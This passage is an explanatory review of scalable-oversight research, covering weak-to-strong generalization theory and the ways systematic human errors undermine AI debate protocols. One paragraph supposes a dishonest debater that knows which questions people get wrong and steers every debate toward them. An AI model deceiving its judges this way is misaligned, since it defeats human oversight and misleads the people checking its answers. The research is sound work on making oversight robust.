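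*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains the usual reasoning behind training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The strong model should already represent the task well, so the labels only have to bring out what it knows. Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that increases the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. This should help where the strong model is more reliable than the weaker one, but it can entrench the strong model's own mistakes.

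A student surpasses its labeller if it learns the correct rule without learning the labeller's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which this happens because the student can't fit those mistakes. Stopping training early can help for a similar reason, as can regularisation, which discourages complicated rules. One line of theory expresses the gain as an inequality, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) states as

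student's error ≤ labeller's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the labels, and ε is a remainder. If the labeller's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and ε is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement over the labeller. Disagreeing with the labels doesn't guarantee improvement either, because ε may be as large as the misfit. The inequality also often requires that the student can represent the correct rule.

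Random mistakes are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. A systematic mistake follows a rule, which a capable model may learn as easily as the correct one. The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment were an extreme case, because the model already favoured those wrong answers.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly imitating weaker models can pull a strong student towards their level and damage its general abilities. It proposes applying the difference between two weaker models, one better at the task than the other, to the strong student. The student then imitates the improvement instead of either model's answers. However, if the better model acquired errors along with its skill, the difference could include them.

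### Systematic human error in debates

Another approach is to make the human labeller's task easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes debate as one such method, in which strong models argue with each other and a person judges the outcome. The debate is meant to reduce a hard question to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, considers what happens when people get some of these easier questions wrong. It models a person as a function that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness. Asking often enough can average out the randomness but not any systematic errors, so a procedure has to be safe despite them. Hilton and Irving discuss a debate protocol meant to tolerate errors on a small share ε of questions, even if nobody knows which ones.

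How one measures that share matters. Suppose a debate breaks a problem into 1,000 small questions and a person judges only one of them. If people get ten wrong, a randomly chosen question has a 1% chance of misleading the judge. But a dishonest debater who knows which ten and can influence the choice may be able to steer every debate towards one of them. Kearns and Li's adversary concentrated its false examples in the same way.

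Irving has also questioned whether debate in its present form can handle systematic errors. He co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI safety research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate protocols lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten arguments that rest on the same mistaken assumption should count for little more than one, but a judge who doesn't notice the shared assumption may treat them as overwhelming evidence.

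*Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling the judge's errors explicitly. It would train debating models against known human biases and analyse verdicts with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell true from false and a general tendency to say "true". This amounts to estimating the rates of false passes and false failures separately. Like rates from anchor points, these estimates might not carry over to questions too hard for anyone to check.

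Experiments on human oversight can also make it look more reliable than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people evaluate AI answers. The evaluators knew things that the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a realistic test needs evaluators who know less than the models.
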